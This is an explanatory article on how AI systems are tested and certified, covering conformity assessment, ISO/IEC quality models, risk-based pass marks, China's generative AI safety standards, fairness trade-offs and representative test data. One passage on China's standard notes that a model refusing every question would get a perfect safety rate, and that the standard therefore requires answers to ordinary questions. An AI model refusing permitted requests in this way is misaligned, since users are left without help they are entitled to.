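# Testing and certification of AI systems

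## What testing and certification mean, and what machine learning changes

Testing an AI system means measuring how it behaves under set conditions. Certifying it means having an independent body confirm in writing that it meets stated requirements. Both practices come from industry, where laboratories test pipes, toys and electrical goods against published standards. They are harder to apply to machine-learning systems, whose behaviour comes from a model fitted to data instead of rules written by a programmer. For these systems, it is often unclear what a test should measure and what result is good enough.

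### An ordinary product: the bicycle helmet

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates bicycle helmets, and its *Bicycle Helmets Business Guidance* explains the rules to manufacturers. Helmets are required to protect the rider's head in a fall or crash. Nobody can check this requirement as stated, so the regulation adds a test method, which is a written procedure that specifies what to do to the product, what to measure and how to compute the result.

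The tester takes at least eight helmets of each size of a model. Two stay at room temperature, two go into the cold (−17 to −13 °C), two into the heat (47 to 53 °C) and two under water, for between 4 and 24 hours. The tester then fixes each helmet to a dummy head with an accelerometer inside and drops it on an anvil, within two minutes of taking it out of the heat, cold or water. The helmet has to hit a flat anvil, which represents pavement, at about 6.2 metres per second, a speed that takes a drop of about two metres. For a rounded or kerb-shaped anvil, the speed is about 4.8 metres per second.

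The threshold is 300 g, or 300 times the acceleration of gravity, and the helmet fails if a single sample exceeds it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), the Commission's own testers look for the worst permitted combination of impact site, anvil, order of impacts and conditioning, and a failure under any permitted combination counts.

After testing, the maker or importer labels each helmet to certify that it complies, and keeps the test records for at least three years. For children's helmets, the maker's own tests are not enough. Under CPSC's *Rules Requiring Third Party Testing*, the results must come from a laboratory accepted by the Commission. The laboratory needs accreditation, which is official recognition that a testing or certifying body is competent. According to CPSC's *Lab Accreditation*, laboratories are assessed against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for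 testing laboratories. A maker may use a laboratory that it owns only if the Commission has accredited it as "firewalled", with extra safeguards against pressure from the owner.

Europe has a route with more outside involvement. BSI's *EU Type Examination Certificate* for a cycling helmet from the British firm Headkayse records that BSI examined the helmet type itself and found that it met the health and safety requirements of the EU regulation on protective equipment. BSI acted as a notified body, an assessor that an EU member state has designated to carry out assessments required by law.

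Somebody also has to vouch for the accreditors. Since 1 January 2026 a single international organisation has coordinated them, according to *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, from BIPM, the international bureau of weights and measures. It promotes acceptance of results from more than 70,000 accredited laboratories, so that a maker need not repeat a test for every market. The chain of oversight ends with the accreditation bodies, which themselves declare that they follow the standard for accreditors, according to *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST. Peer assessment, in which staff of similar bodies examine one another, gives some further assurance.

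### Who assesses, and what they do

The common vocabulary for testing and certification comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard published by ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations. Conformity assessment is any procedure that shows whether a product, process, organisation or person meets stated requirements. The standard classifies assessors by their stake in the outcome.

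A first-party assessor is the maker, or anyone who works under the maker's control, such as a consultant hired to run an internal audit. A second-party assessor has a user's interest in the product. The standard includes buyers, consumer organisations, and regulators who act to protect consumers in this group. A third-party assessor is independent of the maker and has no user's interest in the product.

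What the assessor does is a separate matter from who the assessor is:

| Activity | What happens | With a helmet | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | A tester determines a characteristic by following a procedure | Dropping it on an anvil | Any party |
| Inspection | An inspector examines the object and judges whether it conforms, sometimes by professional judgement | Looking for sharp projections inside the shell | Any party |
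| Audit | An auditor gathers records and other information and evaluates them against requirements fixed beforehand | Going through the maker's test records | Any party |
| Declaration | The maker states that the object meets the requirements | The American compliance label | First party |
| Certification | An independent body states that the object meets the requirements | BSI's certificate | Third party |
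| Accreditation | An accreditation body states that an assessor is competent | Recognition of the drop-test laboratory | Third party |

A test alone does not certify a product. Carnahan and Phelps explain that a test yields information, which somebody must then review before making a decision and issuing a statement. By the international definitions, the American helmet label is a declaration, even though the regulation refers to certifying. Carnahan and Phelps consider declarations suitable where a faulty product would do little harm, or where the law provides penalties and a way to get bad products off the market. A "certificate" can therefore involve very different amounts of outside scrutiny, so a reader has to ask who issued it.

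A certificate's meaning also depends on what the issuer assessed. A management system certificate concerns how an organisation runs its work, and a company can hold one even if nobody has measured any of its products.

Carnahan and Phelps also distinguish design standards from performance standards, which matters a good deal for AI. A design standard for a water pipe might prescribe copper of a given gauge and diameter. A performance standard would prescribe the pressure the pipe must withstand and a way to test for it, and leave the material to the maker. An inspector can check whether a pipe meets a design standard by looking at it, much as one can check conventional software by reading the program.

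### How a trained model differs from a program

*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) presents the audit catalogue of the Austrian testing company TÜV AUSTRIA and illustrates it with a small industrial example. Factories at several sites in Austria use the same type of machine, machine A, to make painted metal parts, some red and some blue. A camera photographs each part, and an AI system has to find scratches in the paint and classify the part as faulty or intact.

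If a programmer wrote this system by hand, the program would contain a rule such as "if the image contains a bright line longer than two millimetres, reject the part". An assessor checking a requirement about two-millimetre scratches could find that rule, read it and, in principle, work out what it does with any image.

Suppose that engineers train a neural network instead. They collect photographs of parts, and people label each one faulty or intact. The network performs simple calculations in layers, and each connection between layers has a number called its weight. The weights are more or less arbitrary at first, so the network's verdicts are too. The training program runs some photographs through the network, computes the error by comparing the verdicts with the labels, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this with more photographs, going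 through the whole collection many times. Nobody writes down what a scratch is. In image networks, the early layers usually come to respond to edges and textures and the later ones to larger structures, but engineers don't specify this and only discover it afterwards.

The aim is good verdicts on parts that the factory has yet to make, which the field calls generalisation. Schweighofer and colleagues express it as a low risk R(f), the average loss of a model f:

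R(f) = ∫ p(x) ∫ L(f(x), y) p(y | x) dy dx

Here x is a photograph, y is the right verdict, and L is the penalty for answering f(x) when the right answer was y. p(x) is the frequency of each kind of photograph, and p(y | x) is the probability that each verdict is right for a given photograph. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one, R(f) is the share of parts that the system misjudges. Nobody can compute this share exactly, because it is an average over everything the camera will ever see. Engineers estimate it from photographs kept out of training. The risk also depends on p(x), so a different mix of parts can change the risk even if the model's weights stay the same.

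A machine learning system still contains code, but the code only multiplies and adds. With other weights it could tell cats from dogs, so an assessor who read all of it would find nothing about scratches. The weights determine the verdicts, but they are a mass of unlabelled numbers. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) write in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that for many AI systems nobody can give a mechanistic explanation that engineers would accept as proof of safety. The evidence for certification therefore has to come from tests, statistics and structured arguments that tie claims to test results.

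An auditor can still examine how the model was developed. Much of the TÜV AUSTRIA catalogue covers this, including where the data came from, how the developers processed it, and why they chose this kind of model. Good practice makes a good detector more likely, but it doesn't show how many scratches the detector misses, so the auditor has to rely mainly on performance testing.

### Where the helmet procedure stops working

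The helmet rule allows no failure within the permitted test conditions. It does not promise safety in every crash, and this must be stated on the mandatory label. If a laboratory applied the same rule to the scratch detector, one misjudged part would mean failure, and probably no detector would ever pass. Because errors are expected, the pass mark has to be a rate. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a product that must decide correctly in at least 99% of cases. On a line that paints 5,000 parts a day, a system could make 50 wrong decisions daily and still meet that requirement. Whether this is acceptable depends on the consequences of a wrong decision, so no single figure can serve as the limit for all AI systems, as 300 g does for all helmets. Bisconti and Galisai observe that a miss rate acceptable in the moderation of online content would be unacceptable in a tool that supports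 medical diagnosis.

Measuring the rate is also difficult. The helmet tester reads the peak acceleration off an instrument, but scoring the detector requires a test oracle, which is a way to determine the correct output. For paint, the oracle is normally a person looking at the part, and two experienced inspectors may well disagree about a hairline mark. The risk formula allows for this disagreement, since p(y | x) can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, but certification requires a verdict.

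People can also disagree about which parts the system is meant for. The maker describes the application domain (the situations a system is meant for and how often they occur) in words, which readers understand differently. Schweighofer and colleagues propose to settle such cases by asking how an "average informed user" would understand the description, on the model of the average consumer in product liability law. That seems a sensible way to limit the dispute, though it replaces a measurement with a judgement about what a reasonable person would think.

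A detector's score also depends on how the tester chooses the test parts. In the Austrian example, 80% of the parts produced are blue. A detector that judges every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly would score about 80% on parts picked at random from production, but 50% on a test set with equal numbers of red and blue parts. Both figures are correct, but readers need to know how the parts were chosen to interpret them. A helmet laboratory has less of this problem because the regulation fixes the anvils, speeds and temperatures.

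Finally, an AI system or its surroundings can change after testing. A helmet stays much the same until it takes a blow, after which its label tells the owner to replace it or send it back. Engineers may retrain a detector on new photographs every few months, and each time the weights change, so the earlier test results describe a model no longer in use. Even if the weights stay fixed, a new lamp or camera in the factory changes the photographs, which can cause errors. Schweighofer and colleagues name industrial quality inspection among the fields where models have failed after changes to the set-up. Bisconti and Galisai conclude that one evaluation at launch is not enough, but they concede that a full evaluation after every change can cost too much. They also point out that many AI techniques involve chance, so the same model can give different outputs for the same input.

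### Where the demand for certificates came from

People still asked for certificates despite these difficulties. In November 2020 the Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German expert network on AI, published the white paper *Certification of AI systems*, with Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel as lead authors. The paper argued that certification could strengthen trust in AI and so increase its use. It found hardly any recognised norms or standards for certifying AI in Germany at the time, and also expressed concern about overregulation.

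They proposed certifying systems selectively, according to how critical each one is in its particular use. Criticality depends on the danger to life and other legally protected interests, and on how much room people have to intervene. By that measure, the scratch detector would probably not need a certificate, but a similar network that looks for cracks in brake discs might. The state should judge criticality where it makes certification compulsory, while companies may judge it themselves where certification is voluntary.

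For systems that do need a certificate, Heesen and colleagues listed minimum criteria that an assessor must always check:

- transparency, traceability, verifiability and accountability
- functional safety and security, including reliability
- avoidance of unintended effects on other systems, people and the environment
- equal treatment and non-discrimination
- protection of privacy and personality
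- self-determination, which includes telling people that an AI system is in use and what part humans play in the decision

A system could earn a kind of "certification plus" by meeting additional criteria: open interfaces, human-centred and user-friendly design with decent working conditions, sustainability, and the marking and limiting of what the system does. Heesen and colleagues recommended certifying the product, or the product together with the process behind it, before launch. Systems that keep learning in use should be recertified at regular intervals.

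Unlike the helmet rule, the list states requirements without test methods or thresholds. It names transparency but gives no way to measure it, and it has no equivalent of the 300 g threshold. Heesen and colleagues knew this and asked researchers to turn general criteria such as transparency into something that businesses and developers could apply.

TÜV AUSTRIA had started on a similar task in 2019 with the machine-learning institute of Johannes Kepler University Linz, and published its first catalogue in 2021. The catalogue sets numerical minimum requirements and statistical tests wherever a property allows them. When Schweighofer and colleagues described the resulting certificate in September 2025, it certified only that a system met the requirements of TÜV AUSTRIA's own catalogue. It was not part of an accredited scheme and could not replace the assessments that the EU's AI Act requires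 for some systems. They wrote that the accredited schemes of the time dealt mostly with management practices or single aspects of performance, because the technical questions were still being researched.

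## Quality criteria and how they become pass marks

The minimum criteria that Heesen and colleagues listed are names of properties. Before a laboratory can test for a property, someone has to turn it into a quality criterion by adding a measure of it and a threshold the system must reach. For AI systems, the maker or the assessor often has to do this separately for each product.

### From a word to a number

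Suppose the factory with the painted metal parts asks for a "reliable" scratch detector. It might want one that judges parts correctly, runs all day without crashing, or still works when the lens is dirty. The first step is to choose one of these characteristics and define it.

If the factory wants correct verdicts, it next has to choose a measure. Accuracy is the share of all parts that the detector judges correctly. The miss rate is the share of scratched parts that it lets through, and the false-positive rate is the share of intact parts that it rejects. Precision is the share of rejected parts that really have a scratch. The factory can set a threshold, such as a miss rate of at most 2%, only after choosing among these measures.

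The choice of measure can matter more than the threshold. If 1% of parts have scratches, a detector that passes every part is 99% accurate and never finds a scratch. Schweighofer and colleagues write that one of the mistakes they see in audits is developers reporting accuracy without looking at precision or recall (the share of faulty parts found).

Construct validity is the social science term for whether a measure captures the property it is named after. One rough check is to imagine a system that plainly lacks the property and ask whether it would still score well. Accuracy fails this check when defects are rare, because a detector that passes every item is still right most of the time. That detector's miss rate would be 100%, but a detector that rejects every item would have a miss rate of zero, so a factory also needs a limit on false positives.

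The same doubt applies to more elaborate tests. Bisconti and Galisai write that AI benchmarks often reward matching surface patterns, so a small change in the test data can lower the score sharply. They also think bias depends too much on context for a single score to express it, and recommend testing for it in scenarios.

### The international quality models

Software engineers have long used standard lists of characteristics for the first step. ISO/IEC 25010, the general quality model for software, divides quality into characteristics such as reliability and security, each with sub-characteristics. ISO/IEC 25059, published in June 2023, adapts the model to AI. The European edition, ISO/IEC's *Quality model for AI systems* (2024), has the same text.

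The reasons for the adaptation appear in a draft of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Quality model for AI systems* (2022). AI systems may work from noisy data, give probabilities as answers and change while in use, and the general model did not cover this well enough. The draft adds six sub-characteristics:

| Sub-characteristic | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Functional adaptability | How accurately the system learns from data or its own past actions and uses this in later predictions |
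| User controllability | How well a user can step in, and in good time |
| Intervenability | How well an operator can step in early enough to prevent harm |
| Robustness | How well the system keeps up its performance "under any circumstances" |
| Transparency | How far appropriate information about the system reaches the people concerned |
| Societal and ethical risk mitigation | How far the system reduces possible risks to society |

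It also adds a note to the entry on functional correctness, the degree to which a system gives correct results. According to the note, AI systems do not usually give correct results in every case, so evaluators have to measure both correct and incorrect results carefully.

These definitions give people a shared vocabulary, but nobody could test a system against them as they stand. No laboratory can test a system under "any circumstances", so a maker who wants to claim robustness must first specify which circumstances the claim covers. Fairness has no entry of its own, but appears in a note on societal and ethical risk mitigation, alongside privacy, the rule of law and labour practices.

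ISO and IEC have revised the model, but the second edition was still a draft in mid-2026. National standards bodies voted on it between 18 December 2025 and 12 March 2026, according to *Quality models for AI systems* (2025) from CEN, the European standards committee. The draft follows the newer versions of the general models. It adds a sub-characteristic for environmental sustainability and a separate model for AI services, which covers matters such as how far a provider can customise the service. ISO/IEC's catalogue entry, *Quality models for AI systems*, lists the vote as closed, and *ISO/IEC 25059*, arc42's reference page for software architects, mentions a final draft. CEN gives July 2027 as the publication date of the European version.

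A companion document, ISO/IEC TS 25058, gives advice on evaluating each sub-characteristic. Its final draft, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for quality evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) systems* (2023), says in the introduction that it sets no exact measurements or thresholds, because these vary from system to system. For functional correctness, it tells evaluators to choose measures that suit the type of problem and the stakeholders' objectives, and it suggests several ways to test:

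- a panel of experts reviews the results, if the system is meant to replace expert judgement
- evaluators compare the system with the one it replaces, or with a similar one
- evaluators use a simulation, if the system acts physically on its surroundings
- evaluators run field trials, if real conditions may differ from those of the test
- evaluators check relations between inputs and outputs, which is known as metamorphic testing (turning a photograph of a part upside down, for example, should not change the verdict)

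A scratch detector typically computes a score for each photograph and rejects the part if the score exceeds a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off means fewer missed scratches but more intact parts rejected. The guidance also tells developers to choose the cut-off with the business users. Engineers often call the cut-off a threshold too, but it is a setting inside the system, whereas a pass mark is a requirement on the results.

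ISO/IEC is preparing a second edition of the guidance, provisionally titled *Measurement and guidance for quality evaluation of AI systems*. It will contain a set of quality measures.

Researchers have criticised the lack of measures. *Challenges and Contributions in Quality of AI-Based Software* (Hamdani, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies published since 2020, 13 of which focused mainly on the limits of existing quality models. According to these studies, ISO/IEC 25059 needs metrics and thresholds, its main characteristics lack specific test methods, and it does not fully cover the requirements of the EU's AI Act. Eleven of the 13 also proposed an extended or new model, which gave the researchers a reason to find fault with the old one. Still, their main complaint, the lack of measures, is consistent with the guidance's own description of itself.

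### A quality model for the trained component

Many entries in the ISO list describe the whole product, which is a further problem for a team that only trains the model. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of co-existence, which means sharing a computer with other programs without disturbing them. The model's developers can't test this by themselves and can only test requirements that follow from it, such as a memory limit.

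Lewis and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, collected 163 quality attributes from three standards and two earlier studies and sorted them into 80 groups of similar attributes. Four of them then marked whether a tester could check each group on the component alone. Their first answers agreed only moderately (a kappa of about 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), and they settled the differences by discussion. They judged 44 groups checkable in this way, and the team merged and redefined these into 30 attributes in seven categories.

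They then invited practitioners from a government technology centre, a software research institute and a large industrial company to take a survey in August and September 2025, and received 22 complete responses. More than half of the respondents either did not know the concept of quality attributes or had only read about it.

The survey first asked respondents which properties they "do (or should)" usually test. Of 128 answers, about 19% concerned accuracy and related measures. Inference quality, response time and bias each made up about 6%, and most other properties came up only once or twice. Because the answers could include properties that respondents only thought they should test, they may actually test even fewer.

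The respondents also rated the 30 attributes and considered reliability, testability, deployability, functional correctness and robustness the most important. They rated explainability, resistance to malicious use, resilience, interpretability, and societal and ethical risk the hardest to test. Explainability was also among the five least important. Ratings were most mixed for attributes such as fairness and inclusivity. Lewis and colleagues suggest that testing these may not seem worth the effort, or that practitioners assume someone else deals with them.

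All 22 respondents agreed, 15 of them strongly, that considering quality attributes reveals more problems before a system goes into production. Lewis and colleagues treat this as support for their model, but it is weak because the respondents were reacting to a favourably worded statement, and nobody counted the problems that teams found with and without the list of attributes.

### How a risk analysis yields a threshold

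A team can use a quality model to identify correctness as something to measure, but it still needs a pass mark. In the TÜV AUSTRIA scheme, Schweighofer and colleagues derive an initial value from the business case and any legal duties. The developers then adjust this value based on a risk analysis of what errors could lead to. The result is a minimum performance requirement, the lowest acceptable value of a measure for a stated use.

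In an invented example, a factory makes 5,000 brake discs a day, 1% of them cracked, and a neural network checks a photograph of each disc. The limit on false positives comes from the business case, because staff have time to re-examine only 100 rejected discs a day. About 50 of these will be cracked, so the network may reject about 50 of the 4,950 sound discs, a false-positive rate of about 1%.

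The risk analysis sets the maximum miss rate. Because a cracked disc can fail on the road, the company decides that no more than one may leave the factory every ten days. The factory makes 500 cracked discs in that time, so the miss rate may be at most 0.2%. If a second check further down the line catches nine out of ten cracks that the network misses, the network's own miss rate may be as high as 2%.

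With the second check, the same company can accept a network that misses ten times as many cracks. A minimum performance requirement is therefore specific to a particular use of a model, and a supplier who sells the network to another factory cannot assume the same requirement applies there. The calculation also depends on how many cracked discs are tolerable, a decision that measurement cannot settle. Assessors need to examine that decision as well as the arithmetic, because it is the most important part.

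The developers must then show, with a statistical test on independent data, that the system meets each requirement. Schweighofer and colleagues let the strictness of this test depend on how much residual risk the developers are willing to bear. That gives the developers a lot of discretion, although they want the system to pass and drivers also bear the risk of a cracked disc.

### Properties that resist a number

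Some properties are not suited to a threshold. Schweighofer and colleagues assess user controllability and transparency qualitatively, and societal and ethical responsibility partly qualitatively. A laboratory could time how long an operator takes to stop a machine, and a limit in seconds might be useful, but it would show little about whether operators notice that they should step in or dare to overrule the system. Counting pages of documentation would be an even worse measure of transparency, because the definition requires appropriate information that reaches the right people.

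Functional adaptability is also hard to turn into a pass mark, because a minimum score assumes that more is better. The 2022 ISO/IEC draft points out that more adaptability is not always better, since a system that learns from its own past decisions may improve or may reinforce a human bias in those decisions.

For such properties, an assessor can still set requirements, for example a stop button that operators have practised using. Deciding whether these requirements are enough takes professional judgement, and two assessors may reach different conclusions.

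### Why general standards leave the threshold open

The brake disc example suggests why ISO/IEC TS 25058 gives no numbers. Bisconti and Galisai argue more generally that a standard covering all AI systems can prescribe kinds of tests and documents but no meaningful pass marks. How much error, delay or variation is tolerable depends on the risks, regulation and expectations in each field. The harm also depends on the larger system that AI is usually part of. A model that predicts equipment failures does little harm directly, but danger can come from how operators interpret its predictions and how maintenance schedules change in response.

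Bisconti and Galisai propose setting numerical limits in a second layer of standards for particular fields, called sectoral profiles. A general standard might describe how to test whether a model handles unfamiliar inputs and whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A profile for clinical decision support would use the same tests and add minimum rates for correctly identifying sick and healthy patients, within specified ranges of disease prevalence. It could also require that stated confidence match accuracy in each demographic group. A railway profile could use the same tests with different limits. Where nobody knows the right limit yet, a standard can require the provider to release the system in stages and watch for signs of harm.

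This division lets laboratories use the same tools and skills in several fields. It also creates a risk, which Bisconti and Galisai mention, that the sector authority and the digital technology authority may each assume the other is checking a given point. The argument only helps if somebody writes the profiles. Until then, a provider can follow the general standard closely and still choose its own pass mark.

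### China's numerical pass marks

China has set numerical pass marks for a broad class of AI systems. In February 2024, its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which covers services that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public. A national standard on the same subject, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), took effect on 1 November 2025.

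Both documents limit "illegal and unhealthy" content in training data to 5%. The provider has to assess each source, such as a website, before collecting data from it, and may not use the source if it exceeds the limit. After collection, the provider checks the data again against the same limit. The 2025 standard specifies that both checks use random samples.

The 2025 standard also sets a pass mark for model outputs, requiring at least 90% of those sampled to be free of all 31 safety risks in its appendix. The 2024 document had already defined this share as the "sampling qualified rate". According to CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published the English translations, some of the risks are widely recognised abroad, such as algorithmic bias and the disclosure of personal data. Others are specific to China's censored internet, including rules for answers about the country's political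 system.

So a broad standard can contain thresholds if its drafters are willing to choose them. This standard is only a partial counterexample to Bisconti and Galisai, because it is mainly aimed at services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and so resembles a sectoral profile. But the same 90% threshold applies to a homework helper and a service that gives medical information, and if Bisconti and Galisai are right, one figure will fit such different uses badly.

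The figure is also a weaker measure of safety than it seems. The rate counts all 31 risks alike, so if a tester spread the samples evenly over them, a model could fail every time on three risks and still score just over 90%. The result also depends on the questions, since failing one answer in ten means something quite different for everyday requests than for questions designed to provoke bad answers. Finally, the rate applies to the model's raw output, so users of a service with a good filter would see fewer failures than the tester found.

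A model that refused every question would have a perfect rate, just as a scratch detector that rejects everything misses nothing. To prevent this, the standard also requires the service to answer all questions except those that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal and unhealthy content, which it must refuse.

### When fairness criteria conflict

Fairness has several reasonable measures, and a system often cannot satisfy all of them at once, a problem that better thresholds cannot solve.

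Suppose a bank uses a model to flag loan applicants who will probably fail to repay, and it wants the model to treat two groups equally. Three requirements seem reasonable. The precision should be the same in both groups, so that a flag is equally trustworthy. The miss rate should be the same, so that the model overlooks the same share of future defaulters in each group. The false-positive rate should also be the same, so that applicants who would repay face the same risk of a wrongful flag.

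Let the precision be 0.8 and the miss rate 0.2 in both groups. The groups differ in their base rate, the share of applicants who would default, which is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. For 1,000 applicants in each group, the numbers are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Defaulters flagged (80%) | 400 | 160 |
| Total flags, if 80% are right | 500 | 200 |
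| Repayers flagged by mistake | 100 | 40 |
| False-positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

An applicant who would repay is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in group A as in group B, even though the model meets the first two requirements exactly. No further training can change this while the other figures stay as they are. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the identity behind it in 2017, in work on tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend:

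FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false-positive rate, p the base rate, PPV the precision and FNR the miss rate. The formula follows from counting. In a group of n people, the model correctly flags p(1 − FNR)n, and for every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Dividing the total number of false positives by the (1 − p)n people who would repay gives the FPR. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different p, their false-positive rates must differ, unless the model makes no false positives.

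The bank can equalise the false-positive rates only by making another measure worse. If it lets group B's rate rise to 20% and keeps the miss rate at 0.2, the model will wrongly flag 160 people and rightly flag 160, so only half the flags in group B will be correct. If it instead lowers group A's rate to 5% and keeps the precision at 0.8, the model can flag only 100 of that group's 500 future defaulters and will miss the other 400.

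When groups default at different rates, a model that catches some defaulters and wrongly flags some repayers cannot have equal false-positive rates, false-negative rates and precision across those groups. A usable fairness criterion has to name the groups, the measure and the largest gap allowed between them. Somebody also has to justify the choice of measure, which depends on whose interests matter most. Applicants who would repay have most reason to care about the false-positive rate, while the bank's loan officers, who act on the flags, may care more about precision. If a certificate calls the model "fair" without naming the measure, readers cannot tell which of these interests it protects.

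The measured base rates may also be wrong. A bank has repayment records only for people it lent to, so if it was stricter with one group in the past, those records may misstate how the groups differ. The identity holds for any labels the tester uses, including wrong ones.

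## Representative test data and statistical acceptance tests

Once a quality criterion has a threshold, testers have to check whether the system reaches it. The threshold applies to all the inputs the system will handle in use, but they can test only a sample. The result depends on how they chose the sample, whether the developers had already used it, and how large it was.

### Why one wrong answer does not show a defect

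In conventional software, a single failed test usually reveals a fault, which a programmer can fix by correcting the faulty line of code. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, points out that this approach doesn't work for a trained network, which has no faulty line to correct. Research on image classifiers suggests that people can always find pictures that such a network gets wrong. A customer may still be satisfied with a network that errs once in 10,000 pictures. Testers should therefore treat a wrong answer as one observation in estimating the network's error rate.

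As with the red and blue parts, the error rate also depends on the mix of cases. In Wiesbrock's example, a maker promises that a network that tells cats from dogs will classify 90% of pictures in Germany correctly. The network recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Two experienced testers check the promise with 1,000 pictures each:

| | Dogs | Cats | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
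| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| Mix in Germany | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

The first tester would accept the network and the second would reject it, although both counted correctly. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the figure relevant to the promise is 90.7%. Either tester could have calculated it by weighting the result for dogs by 3/7 and the result for cats by 4/7.

However, weighting makes the score less precise. The first tester's result for dogs is based on only 100 pictures but makes up 43% of the weighted score. The weighted score's margin of error at 95% confidence is about 3 percentage points, compared with just under 2 for 1,000 pictures drawn at random from the German mix.

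### Writing down the application domain

To avoid such disputes, the parties have to agree on the mix before the test. TÜV AUSTRIA asks developers for a Stochastic Application Domain Definition, which Schweighofer and colleagues divide into three parts. For the scratch detector, these would be:

1. the intended use and operating conditions, such as the type of machine, the places where it runs and how the photographs come about
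2. the technical requirements for inputs, such as the size and colour of the parts, the camera settings and the resolution
3. a sampling plan, which explains how someone with access to the whole domain could draw independent samples from it

The first two parts let another factory work out whether the detector suits its machine. The sampling plan specifies p(x), the term in the risk formula that gives the frequency of each kind of photograph. Without this plan, nobody else can repeat the test.

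Suppose a certificate states that the detector is 80% accurate. If the testers drew parts at random from production, where 80% are blue, the detector could still be wrong about every red part. If the testers took equal numbers of red and blue parts, the detector must have judged at least 60% of the red parts correctly, even if it made no errors on the blue ones. A detector that judged all blue parts and 60% of red parts correctly would score 92% on a random sample from production.

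The factory can use the random sample to estimate how many wrong verdicts to expect. The equal sample makes errors on the rarer colour less likely to be missed, but may give that colour too much weight. A factory that cares about both the total number of errors and the rarer colour can set a separate requirement for each colour.

Separate requirements matter more when the groups are people. Wiesbrock describes a system that has to detect people on railway tracks and may miss at most one in 100 million. It misses one in 10 billion light-skinned people but two in 100 million dark-skinned people. If the groups are equally large, the average is about one in 100 million, so the system roughly meets the requirement even though it is 200 times as likely to miss a dark-skinned person. Wiesbrock proposes applying the limit to each group, using test cases that reflect how members of that group appear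 in the domain.

Schweighofer and colleagues report that developers often get the domain wrong. Some intend a system for all of Europe but train and test it only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Others put filters over ordinary images to imitate certain operating conditions, so neither the training data nor the test data includes the real conditions.

### A probabilistic model of the domain

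A definition in words leaves much to the reader's interpretation. Wiesbrock proposes replacing it with a model of how often each situation occurs, which he calls a probabilistically extended ontology. An ontology is a structured description of the things that can occur in a domain, with their properties and relations.

For a system that detects obstacles in front of a train, the modeller lists elements such as tracks, signals, vehicles and weather, and divides their properties into classes, such as strong, moderate or weak wind. Each combination of classes is an abstract test case with its own probability. In a simpler example with cats and dogs, 3/7 of the animals are dogs and a third of the dogs are black, so the case "black dog" has a probability of 3/7 × 1/3 = 1/7.

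A railway has too many combinations of properties for anyone to estimate the probability of each one. The modeller therefore states only how common each class is by itself and how some properties depend on others (for example, there are fewer pedestrians when it rains). An algorithm then computes the probabilities of the combinations. The tester draws abstract cases at random according to these probabilities and fills in specific values. For example, a "fast" train, defined as one travelling between 50 and 150 km/h, might be given a speed of 87 km/h. A simulator can turn the resulting cases into images.

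Conventional testers often use combinatorial testing, which covers many combinations with few tests. Such a test set would include about as many black dogs as yellowish ones. This is a good way to find unusual faults, but the share of tests passed is a poor indicator of performance in any real environment.

Ideally, the modeller keeps dividing classes until the system is about equally likely to fail on any case within a class. Wiesbrock concedes that this is hardly possible in practice, but argues that a rough model is better than none and cites earlier experiments in support. The evidence is still thin, because a railway research project has only explored the approach and a detailed trial on a concrete AI system is still to come. In the railway example, Wiesbrock gives the vehicles uniform distributions and ignores how they influence one another.

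If the model's frequencies are wrong, even a perfectly conducted test won't reflect real conditions. Giving the frequencies as numbers, rather than describing them in words, lets a customer or auditor dispute a specific value.

### What "representative" should mean

Article 10(3) of the EU's AI Act addresses the representativeness of training, validation and test data. In September 2025, Schweighofer and colleagues found that the term still had no exact definition for large machine-learning datasets. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) had already listed three open questions: how to prove that a dataset is representative, how to measure this for images or text, and which of the datasets need to be representative.

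*Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) defines a sample as representative if its key features have the same distribution as in the actual population. An assessor can check the finished dataset for this by counting, for instance, the red and blue parts. But the check covers only features that someone has listed, and the detector may be sensitive to something else, such as the angle of the light.

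Schweighofer and colleagues instead define test data as representative if the tester drew them independently and at random according to the domain definition. Random samples from real production also include features that nobody listed, in roughly their true proportions. Wiesbrock's method also samples at random, but from a model, so its test data can only include features that the modeller put in.

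Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, made a similar argument against the 2023 draft of the AI Act. They called the phrase "sufficiently representative" meaningless for a test dataset unless the data were a truly random sample, drawn from a well-defined distribution after the model was trained. Article 10 of the draft did not mention randomness.

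They wanted the law to make "functional trustworthiness" central to conformity assessment. Functional trustworthiness consists of a domain definition precise enough for random sampling, minimum performance requirements derived from a risk analysis, and a statistically valid test on independent samples. Doms worked for TÜV AUSTRIA, which had a commercial interest in this approach, but the argument about sampling is standard statistics.

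Nessler and colleagues also objected to rules requiring representative training data. Developers may have good reasons to include extra examples of rare cases or to add artificial ones, and only testing the finished model can show whether this worked. Wiesbrock disagrees and wants training data to meet the same requirements as test data, because unbalanced training data lead to systematic distortions.

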